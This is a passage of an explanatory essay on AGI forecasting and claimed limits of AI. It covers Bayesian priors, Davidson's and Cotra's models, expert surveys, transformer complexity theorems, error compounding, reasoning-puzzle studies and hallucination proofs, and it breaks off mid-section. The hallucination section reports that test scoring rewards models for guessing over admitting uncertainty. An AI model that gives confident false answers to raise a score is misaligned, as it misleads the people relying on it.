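Suppose that in 1956 someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an in-principle limit rules out AGI. If there is no such limit, researchers have a 1% chance of success each year. With a barrier, seventy blank years are certain. Without one, their probability is 0.99⁷⁰, or about 49%. By Bayes' theorem, the new probability of a barrier is:

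0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.49) = 0.18

Seventy years of failure therefore raise the probability from 10% to about 18%. This is a real change, but a barrier is still unlikely.

Suppose that computers were powerful enough only in the last ten of those years. The first sixty years would have passed without success whether or not there was a barrier, so they are irrelevant. Without a barrier, the probability of ten years without success is 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%, so the probability of a barrier rises only to 11%.

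The assumed yearly chance of success matters even more. If it is 5%, seventy years without success raise the probability of a barrier from 10% to 80%, but if it is 0.1%, the probability rises only to about 11%. The failures should therefore most trouble people who thought AGI was easy, as Herbert Simon did in the 1960s, and give little reason for doubt to people who always expected the work to take centuries.

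Comparing only two hypotheses also exaggerates the evidence for a barrier. Suppose someone starts with a 10% belief in a barrier, a 45% belief that AGI has a 1% chance of arriving each year, and a 45% belief that it has a 0.01% chance each year. After seventy years without success, these beliefs become 13%, 29% and 58%. Most of the confidence lost by the 1% view goes to the 0.01% view, because seventy years of failure are almost as likely if AGI is extremely hard as if it is impossible. Failure would count heavily against the 0.01% view only after many thousands of years, so in practice we cannot use the years without success to tell whether AGI is impossible or just very difficult.

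### Laplace's rule

These examples assume a yearly chance of success, but nobody knows what that chance is. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace considered a similar problem when he asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow, for someone who knows only that it has risen every day so far. He assumed that the chance is the same every day and that, before any observations, every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely.

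The same assumptions give a rule for repeated failure. Let p be the unknown chance of success in a given year. Each year draws a random number between 0 and 1, and a year counts as a success if its number is below p. Under Laplace's assumption, p is itself a random number drawn the same way.

1. For n years to fail, p must be smaller than all n of their numbers. There are n + 1 numbers including p, and each is equally likely to be the smallest, so the probability is 1/(n + 1).
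2. For n failures and then a success, the new year's number must be the smallest of all n + 2 numbers, and p must be the second smallest. The probability is 1/(n + 2) × 1/(n + 1).
3. Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance of success in the next year after n failures, which is 1/(n + 2).

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried this rule on AGI, which he defined as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. Attempts to build it had failed for 64 years by 2020, so the rule gave a 1/66 chance of success in the next year and about a 20% chance by 2036.

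He then rejected the rule because it gives absurd answers for the early years. With n = 0, it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year of research and a 91% chance within ten years. Ambitious projects almost never succeed so quickly. The answer also depends on the length of each trial. If a trial lasts a month instead of a year, the chance of success within ten years rises to 99%.

### Starting from a more realistic chance

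Davidson replaced the 50% with a first-year chance f that the user has to justify. After n failures, the chance of success next year is:

1/(n + 1/f)

When f = 1/2, this formula is Laplace's rule. For other values, it treats the initial belief as 1/f earlier trials with exactly one success. If f is 1/300, adding seventy real failures gives one success in 370 trials, so the yearly chance falls only from 0.33% to 0.27%.

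| Chance in the first year | Chance next year after 70 failures | Davidson's chance of AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 1.4% | 20% |
| 1/50 | 0.83% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.59% | 8.9% |
| 1/300 | 0.27% | 4.2% |
| 1/1000 | 0.093% | 1.5% |

The smaller the first-year chance, the less the failures change the estimate. Someone who starts at 1/1000 ends up very doubtful that AGI will come soon, but was already about as doubtful in 1956. Davidson concluded that the failures are good reason to reject very confident predictions of early success, but cannot by themselves justify putting the probability of AGI by 2036 much below 5%. A lower figure has to come mainly from a prior belief that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years.

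The choice of f is therefore crucial, but Davidson described all his arguments for particular values as fairly weak. He looked at several classes of achievement that AGI might resemble. He listed 11 ambitious goals that scientific fields had reached, which took a median of 75 years. But that list leaves out the fields that failed, so he preferred a cautious estimate of 1/300 to an optimistic one of 1/50. He estimated about 1/170 from notable mathematical conjectures, based on the yearly chance that mathematicians would resolve an open one, though he doubted that AGI is much like a conjecture. Technologies that transform all of work and society are so rare that he inferred an upper limit of 1/130. His preferred range was 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as the central figure.

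Forecasters must also choose how much each failure should lower the yearly chance of AGI. After n failures, the full formula for that chance is 1/(1/f + n/v), where a smaller v makes each failure count for more. If f is 1/100 and v is 1, a hundred failures halve the chance to 1/200. If v is 0.1, they reduce it to 1/1100. Such a large drop would make sense if people had good reason to think AGI was either very easy or nearly impossible, because early failures would then rule out the easy case. Davidson saw no such reason and used values of v between 0.5 and 1.

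### When to start counting, and what to count

The natural year to start counting is 1956, when AI became a field. But people have arguably always wanted to automate their work, so the count of failures could start in ancient times. With f = 1/300, starting in 5000 BC reduces the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4.2% to 0.22%, but this counts a Bronze Age year as equal to a year of modern computer science. Davidson corrected for this by weighting years by population, economic growth or technological progress. The roughly seven thousand years before 1956 then amount to between 139 and 220 modern years, and the chance is about 3%.

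A later start has the opposite effect. By some estimates, computing power comparable to the brain's first became affordable around 2000. Ignoring all failures before then raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 12% to 19% if f is 1/50, but makes little difference if f is 1/300, because those failures had little effect anyway.

Calendar years may also be the wrong unit, because a year in which thousands of people work on AI offers more chances to succeed than a year in which a few dozen do. Davidson tried counting each 1% increase in the total research done so far as one trial. He assumed that the total had been growing by about 11% a year, compared with a typical 4.3% for American research. This raised his central estimate for 2036 from 4% to 8%.

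He also tried counting each 1% increase in the computing power used to train the largest AI system as a trial. By his figures, that computing power had grown by nearly eighteen factors of ten between 1956 and 2020, and would grow by another three to six by 2036. Counting so many trials in so short a time, and giving weight to a later start date, raised his estimate to 15%. This method assumes that computing power drives progress toward AGI. If progress depends mainly on new ideas, the method exaggerates the number of real attempts.

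Combining the methods gave a central estimate of 8%, and other assumptions he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%. The central estimate includes a 10% initial probability that AGI is impossible. In a separate calculation, he started with 20%. The failures up to 2020 raised that probability to only 23% when f, the first-year chance of success, was 1/300, but to 67% when f was 1/10. He took the 67% figure as a reason to distrust such a high first-year chance, but someone who expected quick success in 1956 should accept that figure.

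One objection is that AGI may need several separate achievements, such as reliable memory and long-range planning, rather than a single discovery that could happen in any year. Success in 1957 would then have been almost impossible. Davidson modelled this by requiring two or more independent achievements while keeping the chance of success within the first century the same. This moved some probability from the early decades to later ones, and the estimate for 2036 rose from 4.2% to 5.4% with two achievements and 6.9% with a hundred. The result depends on not knowing how many achievements are still missing. Someone who knew that ten were missing should give a much lower figure.

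A more serious limitation is that the model uses only one fact about the state of AI, which is that AGI has not arrived. A year that produced a weak chess program counts the same as a year that produced a system able to write software and prove theorems. Davidson deliberately left out evidence of such progress because he wanted a starting point that people could adjust. By 2026, that evidence had become far more informative than the number of years without AGI.

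### Biological anchors

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then Davidson's colleague at the foundation Open Philanthropy, tried to estimate how much computation AGI would need. Her forecast was about "transformative AI". Karnofsky's *Forecasting transformative AI* uses the term for systems that can automate essentially all the human work needed for scientific and technological progress. This definition is at least as demanding as most definitions of AGI, except that it does not require every human ability.

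Her method has three steps:

1. Use facts about biology, the "anchors", to guess how much computation it would take to train such a system.
2. Project how quickly computing power will become cheaper, how much companies will spend on it, and how much better training methods will become.
3. Find when a company could first afford the necessary training.

Two of the anchors show how widely the guesses vary. One is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. If a brain does the equivalent of 10¹⁵ operations per second, it performs about 10²⁴ over thirty years, or about 10⁹ seconds. The other is all the computation in the nervous systems of animals throughout evolution, which Cotra put at about 10⁴¹ operations. The anchors that most influenced her result lie in between. They are estimates of the computation needed to train a neural network somewhat larger than the brain, which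 depends on how long the system must work at a task before it learns whether it has succeeded. For the hardest version, with tasks lasting days to months, Karnofsky put the cost of training in 2021 at roughly a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world.

According to Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, Cotra gave a 10% chance that all of the anchors were much too low. Overall, she put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. In *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra (2020) warned that the particular numbers were still very much in flux.

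If computing power was the main obstacle, most of the seventy years without success are weak evidence of a barrier. By the report's estimates, a large AI model before 2020 was about the size of a honeybee's brain, and GPT-3, from 2020, was a little smaller than a mouse's. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ operations, a third of what a human brain performs in thirty years, and no earlier system had used more. Such models would have fallen short of human-level intelligence with or without a barrier. This corresponds to the case in the worked example where only the last ten years count.

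The reasoning fails if AGI mainly needs a clever idea. Such an idea might take little computing power to run, so a researcher in 1975 might have found one that made a small computer intelligent. In that case the early decades were real attempts, and their failure counts as evidence. Karnofsky acknowledged that computing power might not be the bottleneck, since developers also need a way to give a system enormous numbers of attempts at the tasks that matter.

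Cotra's approach also makes future failures more informative. Suppose the computation used in training runs grew 3.6-fold each year after GPT-3. By 2026 they would use about 2,000 times as much as GPT-3 did, which is several hundred times what a brain performs in thirty years. If AGI had an even chance of arriving by the time training reached that thirty-year figure, it should more likely than not have arrived by now. Anyone who thinks it hasn't should therefore give that hypothesis less weight. The absence of AGI is much weaker evidence against the evolutionary anchor, which requires far more computation than is yet within reach.

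### What went wrong with the 2050s forecast

By early 2026, Cotra's date looked much too late to many forecasters. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, found that she had predicted the growth in spending and the fall in the price of computing fairly well. Her main error was expecting training methods to become only about 30% more efficient each year, when later data suggested that their efficiency tripled each year. Together with longer training runs, this meant that effective computing power, the amount of computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it, grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had expected.

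Effective computing power takes about 22 years to grow a trillionfold if it multiplies by 3.6 each year, and about 12 years if it multiplies by 10.7. Davidson's own version of the model, published in 2023, had a median of 2043. Replacing its growth rates with the measured ones moved the median to about 2030.

Cotra's figure for algorithms, which she said was the part of her model she had studied least, came mainly from one study of programs that classify images. Over seven years, researchers had cut the computation needed to match a 2012 program by a factor of 44, or about 1.7 a year. She assumed slower progress on AGI because image classification is a narrow problem that researchers can work on directly, with a clear test of success. But later research found that efficiency improves faster on hard tasks, where there is more left to discover.

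This is good evidence that one of her inputs was wrong, but weaker evidence that her date was wrong, since nobody knows how much computation AGI needs. Alexander calls the 2050s implausible partly because other forecasters now give dates from the late 2020s to the 2040s, but they may all be making the same mistake. He also points to progress on long tasks. In February 2026, AI systems could do most tasks that take people seconds and many that take hours, and were close to doing tasks that take a day. By November, the evaluation organisation METR reported that public models succeeded about half the time on tasks, mostly in software, that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That is clear progress towards AGI under OpenAI's definition, but it covers only some kinds of work.

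### What surveys and predictions have said

Forecasts of AGI have a poor reputation, partly because the dates that Simon and Minsky predicted passed without it. In *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive. The predictions contradicted one another considerably, and most commonly put AI 15 to 25 years in the future. Armstrong and Sotala's 2012 finding that experts' predictions were indistinguishable from other people's was wrong. In *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, Grace (2016) traced it to an error in how they built and read a spreadsheet, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed with her.

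The collection is also a biased sample. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute point out that people who thought AI was close were probably more likely to publish a prediction, since someone who expects no result for a century has little reason to announce it. Donald Michie's survey of computer scientists in the early 1970s covered about ten times as many people as are known to have made public predictions before 1980. Most respondents thought human-level AI would not arrive by 2014. The famous forecasts were therefore much bolder than general opinion in the field.

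Katja Grace and her colleagues later surveyed much larger groups of researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. They asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The table shows the year by which the typical respondent thought this had a 50% chance of happening, assuming no major disruption to science.

| Survey | Respondents | Median year for a 50% chance |
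|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 |

The median hardly moved in six years, then moved 13 years closer in one, after ChatGPT had made language models widely familiar. Small changes in wording also had a large effect. When the 2023 survey asked when machines would be able to do every occupation, the median was 2116, 69 years later than the median for every task. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates should be close. The gap suggests that many respondents had no stable view, and that their answers are better read as opinions than as measurements.

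In March 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, most of them researchers. About 76% thought it unlikely or very unlikely that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. The question covered only that route to AGI, so a respondent who expected AGI soon from a new method could still answer "very unlikely". The responses do show that many specialists doubted the central assumption of Cotra's forecast.

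### Do false dawns discredit the latest forecasts?

Sceptics can reply that enthusiasts have announced the approach of AGI since the 1950s and have been wrong every time, so people should expect the present forecasts to fail as well. Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, made a related objection to Cotra. *Bio Anchors* quotes a paraphrase of his view, which is that even when AGI is only two years away, somebody will publish a biological estimate putting it thirty years away. Cotra's 2020 estimate, which put AGI in the 2050s, fits that pattern, though Yudkowsky expected AGI sooner than she did.

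Evidence supports part of the sceptics' reply. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, examined five cases in detail, and Armstrong's summary lists the general overconfidence of experts among the lessons. But two of the five cases were Dreyfus's criticism of AI and Searle's Chinese room, so overconfidence is not limited to enthusiasts. Dreyfus was also too confident in his early doubts about what computers could do in chess and ordinary language.

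The median forecast date in surveys since 2016 has come closer, whereas it should have kept receding if forecasters were always too optimistic. In 2022, Cotra also moved her own median from the 2050s to 2040. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected machines to write good school essays by about 2026, and language models could do so by 2023. One milestone proves little, and opinion can move in the wrong direction, but this differs from the 1960s, when progress fell short of forecasts.

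These forecasts, like the early ones, are too certain. Marius Hobbhahn, who reviewed Cotra's model in 2022, objected that it used single values instead of ranges for quantities such as the growth in efficiency. As a result, it gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely. Correcting for this overconfidence means allowing for both earlier and later dates, and doesn't justify moving every forecast later.

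A worthless forecast is not evidence against what it predicts. Suppose there is a 20% chance of AGI within twenty years, and enthusiasts would announce its approach whether or not it was coming. Their announcement would leave the chance at 20%. If they were more likely to announce it when it was coming, say 90% of the time against 60% otherwise, the announcement would raise the chance to 27%. It could lower the chance only if enthusiasts were less likely to announce AGI when it was near, and nothing in the record suggests that.

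Past predictions that AGI was near have failed often enough to give us good reason to ignore a new one that rests only on the forecaster's confidence. We still have to estimate how hard AGI is, using base rates like Davidson's and evidence from current systems about which abilities are still missing.

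## Proven limits of neural networks and what lifts them, 2017 to 2026

Most leading AI systems use the transformer, a neural network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017. Theorists have since proved several limits on what transformers can do. A theorem is stronger evidence of a software barrier than any number of failed attempts, but it holds only under its stated conditions, and engineers can sometimes change those.

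### How a transformer produces text

A transformer turns each token of the text so far, a word or piece of a word, into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention gives every position a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that depend on the content. A small network then transforms the list at each position separately. After the last layer, the transformer assigns a probability to every possible next token. The surrounding software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the stack again for the next token.

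A transformer uses the same number of layers for easy and hard questions. GPT-3 uses 96 for each token, whether it is completing "The capital of France is" or giving the last digit of a long calculation. A longer text gives attention more positions to average over, but the network does that work in parallel, so the number of sequential steps stays the same. This parallel design also makes it practical to train transformers on enormous amounts of text.

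### What one pass can compute

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved a limit on what a transformer can compute in a single pass, when it must answer immediately after reading the question. If it stores its numbers with a realistic number of digits, it can solve only problems in the class TC⁰. These are the problems that circuits of threshold gates can solve at one fixed depth for inputs of every length, using a number of gates that grows no faster than some power of the length. A threshold gate outputs 1 if at least k of its inputs are 1, and a circuit's depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from input to output. They proved the limit by showing that these circuits can imitate any such transformer.

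TC⁰ includes adding, multiplying and finding which of two symbols is more common. It probably excludes many tasks in which each step depends on the one before. Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal (2024), in *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models*, give the example of tracking five balls as someone repeatedly swaps them. Suppose balls A to E start in positions 1 to 5.

| Swap | Order afterwards |
|---|---|
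| Start | A B C D E |
| Positions 1 and 3 | C B A D E |
| Positions 3 and 5 | C B E D A |
| Positions 2 and 4 | C D E B A |

Someone who remembers the current order can follow any number of swaps, one at a time. A transformer that answers in one pass must do all the work within its layers. It can shorten the work by merging neighbouring swaps into single rearrangements, then merging those in pairs, and so on. A thousand swaps need ten rounds of merging, and a million need twenty. The number of rounds grows slowly with the number of swaps, but the number of layers is fixed.

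Tracking five balls is one of the hardest problems in a class called NC¹, meaning every other problem in NC¹ can be translated into it. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different classes, as most specialists believe, no transformer can give the right answer in one pass for swap sequences of every length. The same difficulty applies to working out what a piece of code does or who holds which object at the end of a long story.

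The limit applies only to some neural networks. In experiments by Merrill and colleagues, transformers with a fixed number of layers did not learn to track the rearrangements, but a single-layer recurrent network did. Recurrent networks are an older design that carries a memory from each token to the next, which makes them harder to run in parallel and slower to train. Merrill and Sabharwal suggest that any design as parallel as the transformer will have similar limits.

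The theorem also has weaknesses as an argument about real systems. It concerns perfect answers on sufficiently long inputs, so a network with a hundred layers might handle every sequence anyone would ask about. Also, nobody has proved that TC⁰ and NC¹ differ. In November 2026 Anthropic released a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that had been open for decades. The theorist Lance Fortnow explains in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that even this result does not supply a technique for separating ordinary complexity classes such as TC⁰ and NC¹.

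### What intermediate steps add

The theorem no longer applies if the transformer can read its own earlier output before answering. A model that writes "CBADE, CBEDA, CDEBA" only has to combine the latest order with the next swap, which takes a few layers. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. In *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024), small transformers that had to answer immediately were right about 20% of the time on most versions of a five-object task, no better than guessing. They could manage the task when they wrote out the partial results.

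Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, proved how much power the additional steps provide. For an input of n tokens, the results are:

| Intermediate steps | What a transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| Proportional to log n | At most slightly more |
| Proportional to n | Any task that needs a fixed number of memory states, such as tracking the swaps |
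| Up to any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P |

The proof shows how a transformer can imitate a Turing machine. For each step of the machine, the transformer generates a token that records the symbol written, the direction moved and the new state. It adds up all the earlier moves to find the machine's current position, then uses attention to find the machine's last visit to that position and retrieve the symbol it left there. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that a transformer can simulate any Turing machine if the number of steps is unlimited.

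A transformer that may keep writing therefore has no limits in principle except those that apply to all software. The fixed number of layers limits only what the network can do in a single pass, much as exclusive-or was beyond perceptrons with only one layer. The amount of computation is still a problem. A method that takes n³ steps on a text of n tokens would have to write a trillion tokens for a text of 10,000, and Merrill and Sabharwal think that running a large transformer for a polynomial number of steps is likely to be impractical. Engineers can also pass the data through the same layers repeatedly instead of having the transformer write out its steps. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) cites a proof that such "looped" transformers can do anything a deterministic chain of thought can do, in the same number of rounds.

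### What a network can represent and what it learns

These results show that suitable transformers exist, but not that training will find them. The best-known theorem in favour of neural networks, the universal approximation theorem, has the same limitation. Around 1989, George Cybenko and, separately, Kurt Hornik and his colleagues proved that a network with a single hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as desired, if the layer is large enough.

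A function of one input shows why it works. A unit in the hidden layer can produce a steep step from 0 to 1 at a chosen point. Subtracting a second step that rises slightly later leaves a narrow bump. Enough bumps, each with the right height, can approximate any continuous curve. But the number of bumps may be enormous, since a function of 100 inputs would need 10¹⁰⁰ of them with ten along each input.

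Landgrebe and Smith, who argue that AGI is impossible, accept that the theorem shows representation is not the bottleneck. But they note that it does not guarantee that training on finite data will find the right weights. It also assumes a fixed function on a bounded region, whereas the world keeps changing. The point about training matters most here because experiments confirm it.

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, October 2026) compared seven theories of transformers with the behaviour of trained networks on 19 tasks. One task was parity, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s contains an odd number of 1s. Parity is in TC⁰, and a transformer can represent a solution. Yet small transformers trained on 65,536 eight-digit examples, drawn from only 256 possible strings, got just 50% to 59% of those training examples right.

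A likely reason is that changing any one digit changes the answer. Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin showed in 2024 that when a transformer's weights compute such a function well, a small change to them ruins the result. Training improves a network through small changes, so it has no gradual path to those weights. The obstacle can depend on what the training rewards. Small transformers failed to learn whether a graph contained a particular edge when trained with feedback only on the final answer, but could learn it with feedback on every edge.

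No theory predicted all the results. Membership of TC⁰ correctly predicted only 10 of the 19 results when the researchers trained networks from scratch. The other nine tasks were classed as easy because they are in TC⁰, but the networks failed to learn them. This doesn't contradict the theorem, since membership only means that the theorem doesn't rule a task out. The best theory, which treats attention as simple counting, correctly predicted 16 results.

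Altabaa and colleagues also tested large commercial models. Without intermediate reasoning, these models failed on most of the tasks as the inputs grew, including some tasks that much smaller networks had learned. With reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-5 solved most tasks, including parity, at every length up to the maximum of 128. It still failed on adding long binary numbers, on one retrieval task, and on matching brackets, though the researchers attribute the bracket failure to the unusual answer format. Reasoning helps with learning as well as representation, because a model that keeps a running count needs to learn only one simple step.

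### Does every long answer go wrong?

Yann LeCun argues that producing text one token at a time is itself a fatal flaw. According to PPC Land's *lecun calls auto regressive llms doomed at nyu seminar*, his slides for a talk in September 2025 gave the probability that an answer of n tokens is correct as:

P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

Here, e is the chance that any one token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. According to the slides, this was "not fixable (without a major redesign)".

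| Error rate per token | 100 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 10,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | almost 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The algebra is right, but it rests on three assumptions that Miranda (2026) identifies in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*: every token is equally risky, errors are independent, and no error can be corrected. The last is the most doubtful. If a model that is on track has a 1% chance of going off track at each step, and a model that is off track has a 10% chance of recovering, then as the text grows, the chance that the model is on track levels off at 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.01), or about 91%.

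Models can recover from some errors in their reasoning. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) tested this by planting mistakes in models' reasoning on mathematics problems. Every model tested corrected some of them, including models whose makers had not advertised any training for this. But the planted mistakes made every model except DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model, noticeably less accurate.

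*Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) disputes the assumption that every token carries the same risk of error, citing evidence that only about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depend much on distant context. If only those tokens carried a 1% risk, a 1,000-token answer would be correct about 40% of the time, instead of 0.004% if every token did. Without some way to correct errors, that chance would still fall towards zero as answers grew longer, so LeCun's conclusion would still apply, but to longer texts.

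A verifier, a program that checks each step, lets a model correct errors by discarding steps that fail and trying again. Formal mathematics is a hard test because one invalid step ruins a proof. AI wrote the proof of VP ≠ VNP, which passed the proof checker Lean. METR's finding that models complete many day-long software tasks also counts against rapid, unavoidable decay, since programmers and AI agents can both run their code and fix what fails. Where no reliable check exists, as in much legal or historical writing, the formula may be more accurate.

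According to Brown University (2026), LeCun still regarded language models as essentially a dead end for human-level AI in April 2026, and his new company had raised more than $1 billion to develop world models. His position also rests on his views about what models can learn from text, which do not depend on the formula.

### Multiplying long numbers

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and her colleagues looked for compounding errors in tasks with many steps. They reported that GPT-4 got 59% of multiplications right when both numbers had three digits, 4% with four digits and none with five. Multiplying two three-digit numbers by hand requires nine single-digit products, and multiplying two four-digit numbers requires sixteen. If each product carried the same independent risk of error, accuracy should have fallen only to about 39% with four digits. The much steeper fall suggests that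 GPT-4 was not reliably following the procedure.

Dziri and her colleagues concluded that the models matched pieces of a problem to calculations they had seen in training. When they trained GPT-3 on a large set of multiplications, it solved new problems of the same sizes almost perfectly but failed on larger ones. This was good evidence about those models and that training method.

Failure at long multiplication was not evidence of a limit on transformers. Multiplication is in TC⁰, so the one-pass theorem doesn't rule it out. In 2024 Yuntian Deng, Yejin Choi and Stuart Shieber trained a small version of GPT-2 to multiply nine-digit numbers with up to 99% accuracy without writing out any steps. They first trained it with written steps, then removed the steps a few at a time. Ordinary training on the same network could not get beyond four digits. A current model can also get an exact answer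 by using a calculator or writing a line of code. But GPT-5's trouble with long binary addition shows that careful calculation in text is still unreliable, even with reasoning.

### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 researchers at Apple tested reasoning models on puzzles whose difficulty they could increase step by step. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves. The other puzzles involved jumping checkers, stacking blocks and ferrying pairs of people across a river under rules about who may be left together.

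*The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports that ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on easy puzzles, while reasoning models did better on harder ones. Beyond a certain puzzle size, both kinds failed completely. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but no longer succeeded by about ten disks. Near the point of collapse, the models began using fewer tokens for reasoning, although they had plenty left. Supplying the correct method in the prompt hardly helped.

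Alex Lawsen replied within days that the tests were partly unfair. The models had to print every move, and a solution for 15 disks takes 32,767 moves. At about ten tokens per move, that requires 330,000 tokens, but the limit was 64,000. He also noted that the river puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, yet the researchers counted those cases as failures. When he asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, models wrote one.

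Both criticisms are correct, but they explain only part of the result. The Tower of Hanoi with ten disks requires 1,023 moves, or about 10,000 tokens, which fits easily within the limit. Claude also failed on the river puzzle with three pairs, which can be solved in 11 moves, so length probably doesn't explain that failure. The Tower of Hanoi is more common in textbooks and programming courses than the river puzzle, which suggests that the model relied on familiarity.

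The collapse on long solutions was avoidable. In November 2025 Elliot Meyerson and colleagues reported in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* that a system built on a small OpenAI model had solved the puzzle with 20 disks, making all 1,048,575 moves correctly. The system prompted the model for one move at a time and chose each move by a vote among several attempts.

Voting can make long solutions much more reliable. Suppose each attempt at a move is wrong 1% of the time. With one attempt per move, the system would complete the puzzle with a probability of about 10⁻⁴⁵⁷⁷. If it instead repeats each move until one answer is four votes ahead, a wrong answer wins about once in 96 million moves, and the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 1%. This assumes that the attempts fail independently, which is not true when they share a misunderstanding. The system also received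 the rule for choosing each move, so it demonstrated reliable execution rather than the ability to discover a solution.

### Proofs that hallucination is unavoidable

A hallucination is a false statement that a model presents as fact. In *Hallucination is Inevitable* (2024), Ziwei Xu, Sanjay Jain and Mohan Kankanhalli proved that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible subject. Their argument resembles Turing's proofs from 1936:

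1. List all the models that some program can generate, as M₁, M₂, M₃ and so on, and list all possible questions as Q₁, Q₂, Q₃ and so on.
2. Define the "correct" answer to Qₙ as something different from what each of the first n models would answer.
3. Model M₅ is then wrong about Q₅ and every question after it, and the same is true of any other model from its own place in the list onwards.

The correct answers are computable, because a program can run the first n models and choose an answer that none of them gave. So for any such list of models, there is a computable set of correct answers, at least one of which each model gets wrong.

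The proof does not depend on anything specific to transformers or language. If a program could reproduce a person's answers, the same construction would yield correct answers that contradict that person's. The proof also describes an extreme worst case, because it chooses the correct answers solely to contradict the models, and nothing suggests that facts about medicine or geography have this form. It counts any answer except the correct one as a hallucination, including "I don't know".

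Adam Kalai and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, proved a more practical result in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). It concerns how base models, which have learned only to predict text, handle facts with no pattern, such as birthdays. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model can be expected to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The proof uses an estimate that goes back to Turing, in which the share of observations that have appeared only once indicates how likely the next one is to be new. A base model cannot know a birthday it has never seen, but it produces a plausible date anyway.

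Software, like people, can decline to answer when it cannot work out a fact such as a stranger's birthday. Kalai and his colleagues point out that a program that gave answers from a fixed list and replied "I don't know" to everything else would never hallucinate, though it would be much less useful. They blame the persistence of hallucination partly on tests that give one point for a correct answer and none for either an error or "I don't know", because guessing can then raise a score but never lower it. If tests deducted three points for each error, guessing would raise the expected score only when the model was more than 75% likely to be right.

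Models already differ greatly in how often they decline to answer. OpenAI compared two of its small reasoning models on a test of obscure facts. The older one, o4-mini, declined to answer 1% of the questions, got 24% right and 75% wrong. A small version of GPT-5 declined 52%, got 22% right and 26% wrong. It gave slightly fewer correct answers than o4-mini but made about a third as many errors.

Even a model that knew its own limits perfectly would still make some errors. In *Information-Theoretic Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) argues that every task has a maximum reliability, set by how much of the answer the available context determines. A translator putting "you" into French without knowing whether the speaker is addressing a friend or a stranger will sometimes choose wrongly between *tu* and *vous*. More context can remove this kind of error, but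 a larger model cannot, and a human translator with the same sentence would have the same problem. Majumdar also finds that generating text token by token lowers the maximum further, by an amount that depends on how closely the answer's tokens are related.

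## Claimed proofs that general AI is impossible, 2022 to 2026

The theorems about transformers concern one design, or one way of using it. Some researchers claim to have proved much more. One claim is that no machine-learning method, present or future, could produce human-level AI in a realistic time. If that is correct, AGI might still be possible in principle, but not by the method the leading AI companies use. According to other claims, no computer program could ever have general intelligence, which would make AGI impossible even in principle.

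### The Ingenia theorem

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, claim to prove that creating a system with human-level cognition is intractable. They assume that the mind works by computation, so they accept that a program with human abilities is possible in principle. But they argue that nobody can find one by learning from data without an astronomical amount of time or data.

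To make the claim exact, they imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions. She can repeatedly draw error-free examples of what people do in different situations, and she can use any learning method, including those not yet invented. Real engineers have messier data and fewer methods, so anything too hard for Dr Ingenia should be too hard for them.

Her problem is called AI-by-Learning. Each situation s is a string of n binary digits, and each behaviour is another string. Dr Ingenia draws pairs of situations and behaviours from a distribution D. She has to find a program A, no longer than K digits, that satisfies:

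Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

- B is the set of all possible behaviours, and |B| is how many there are.
- Bₛ is the set of behaviours that would be human-like in situation s.
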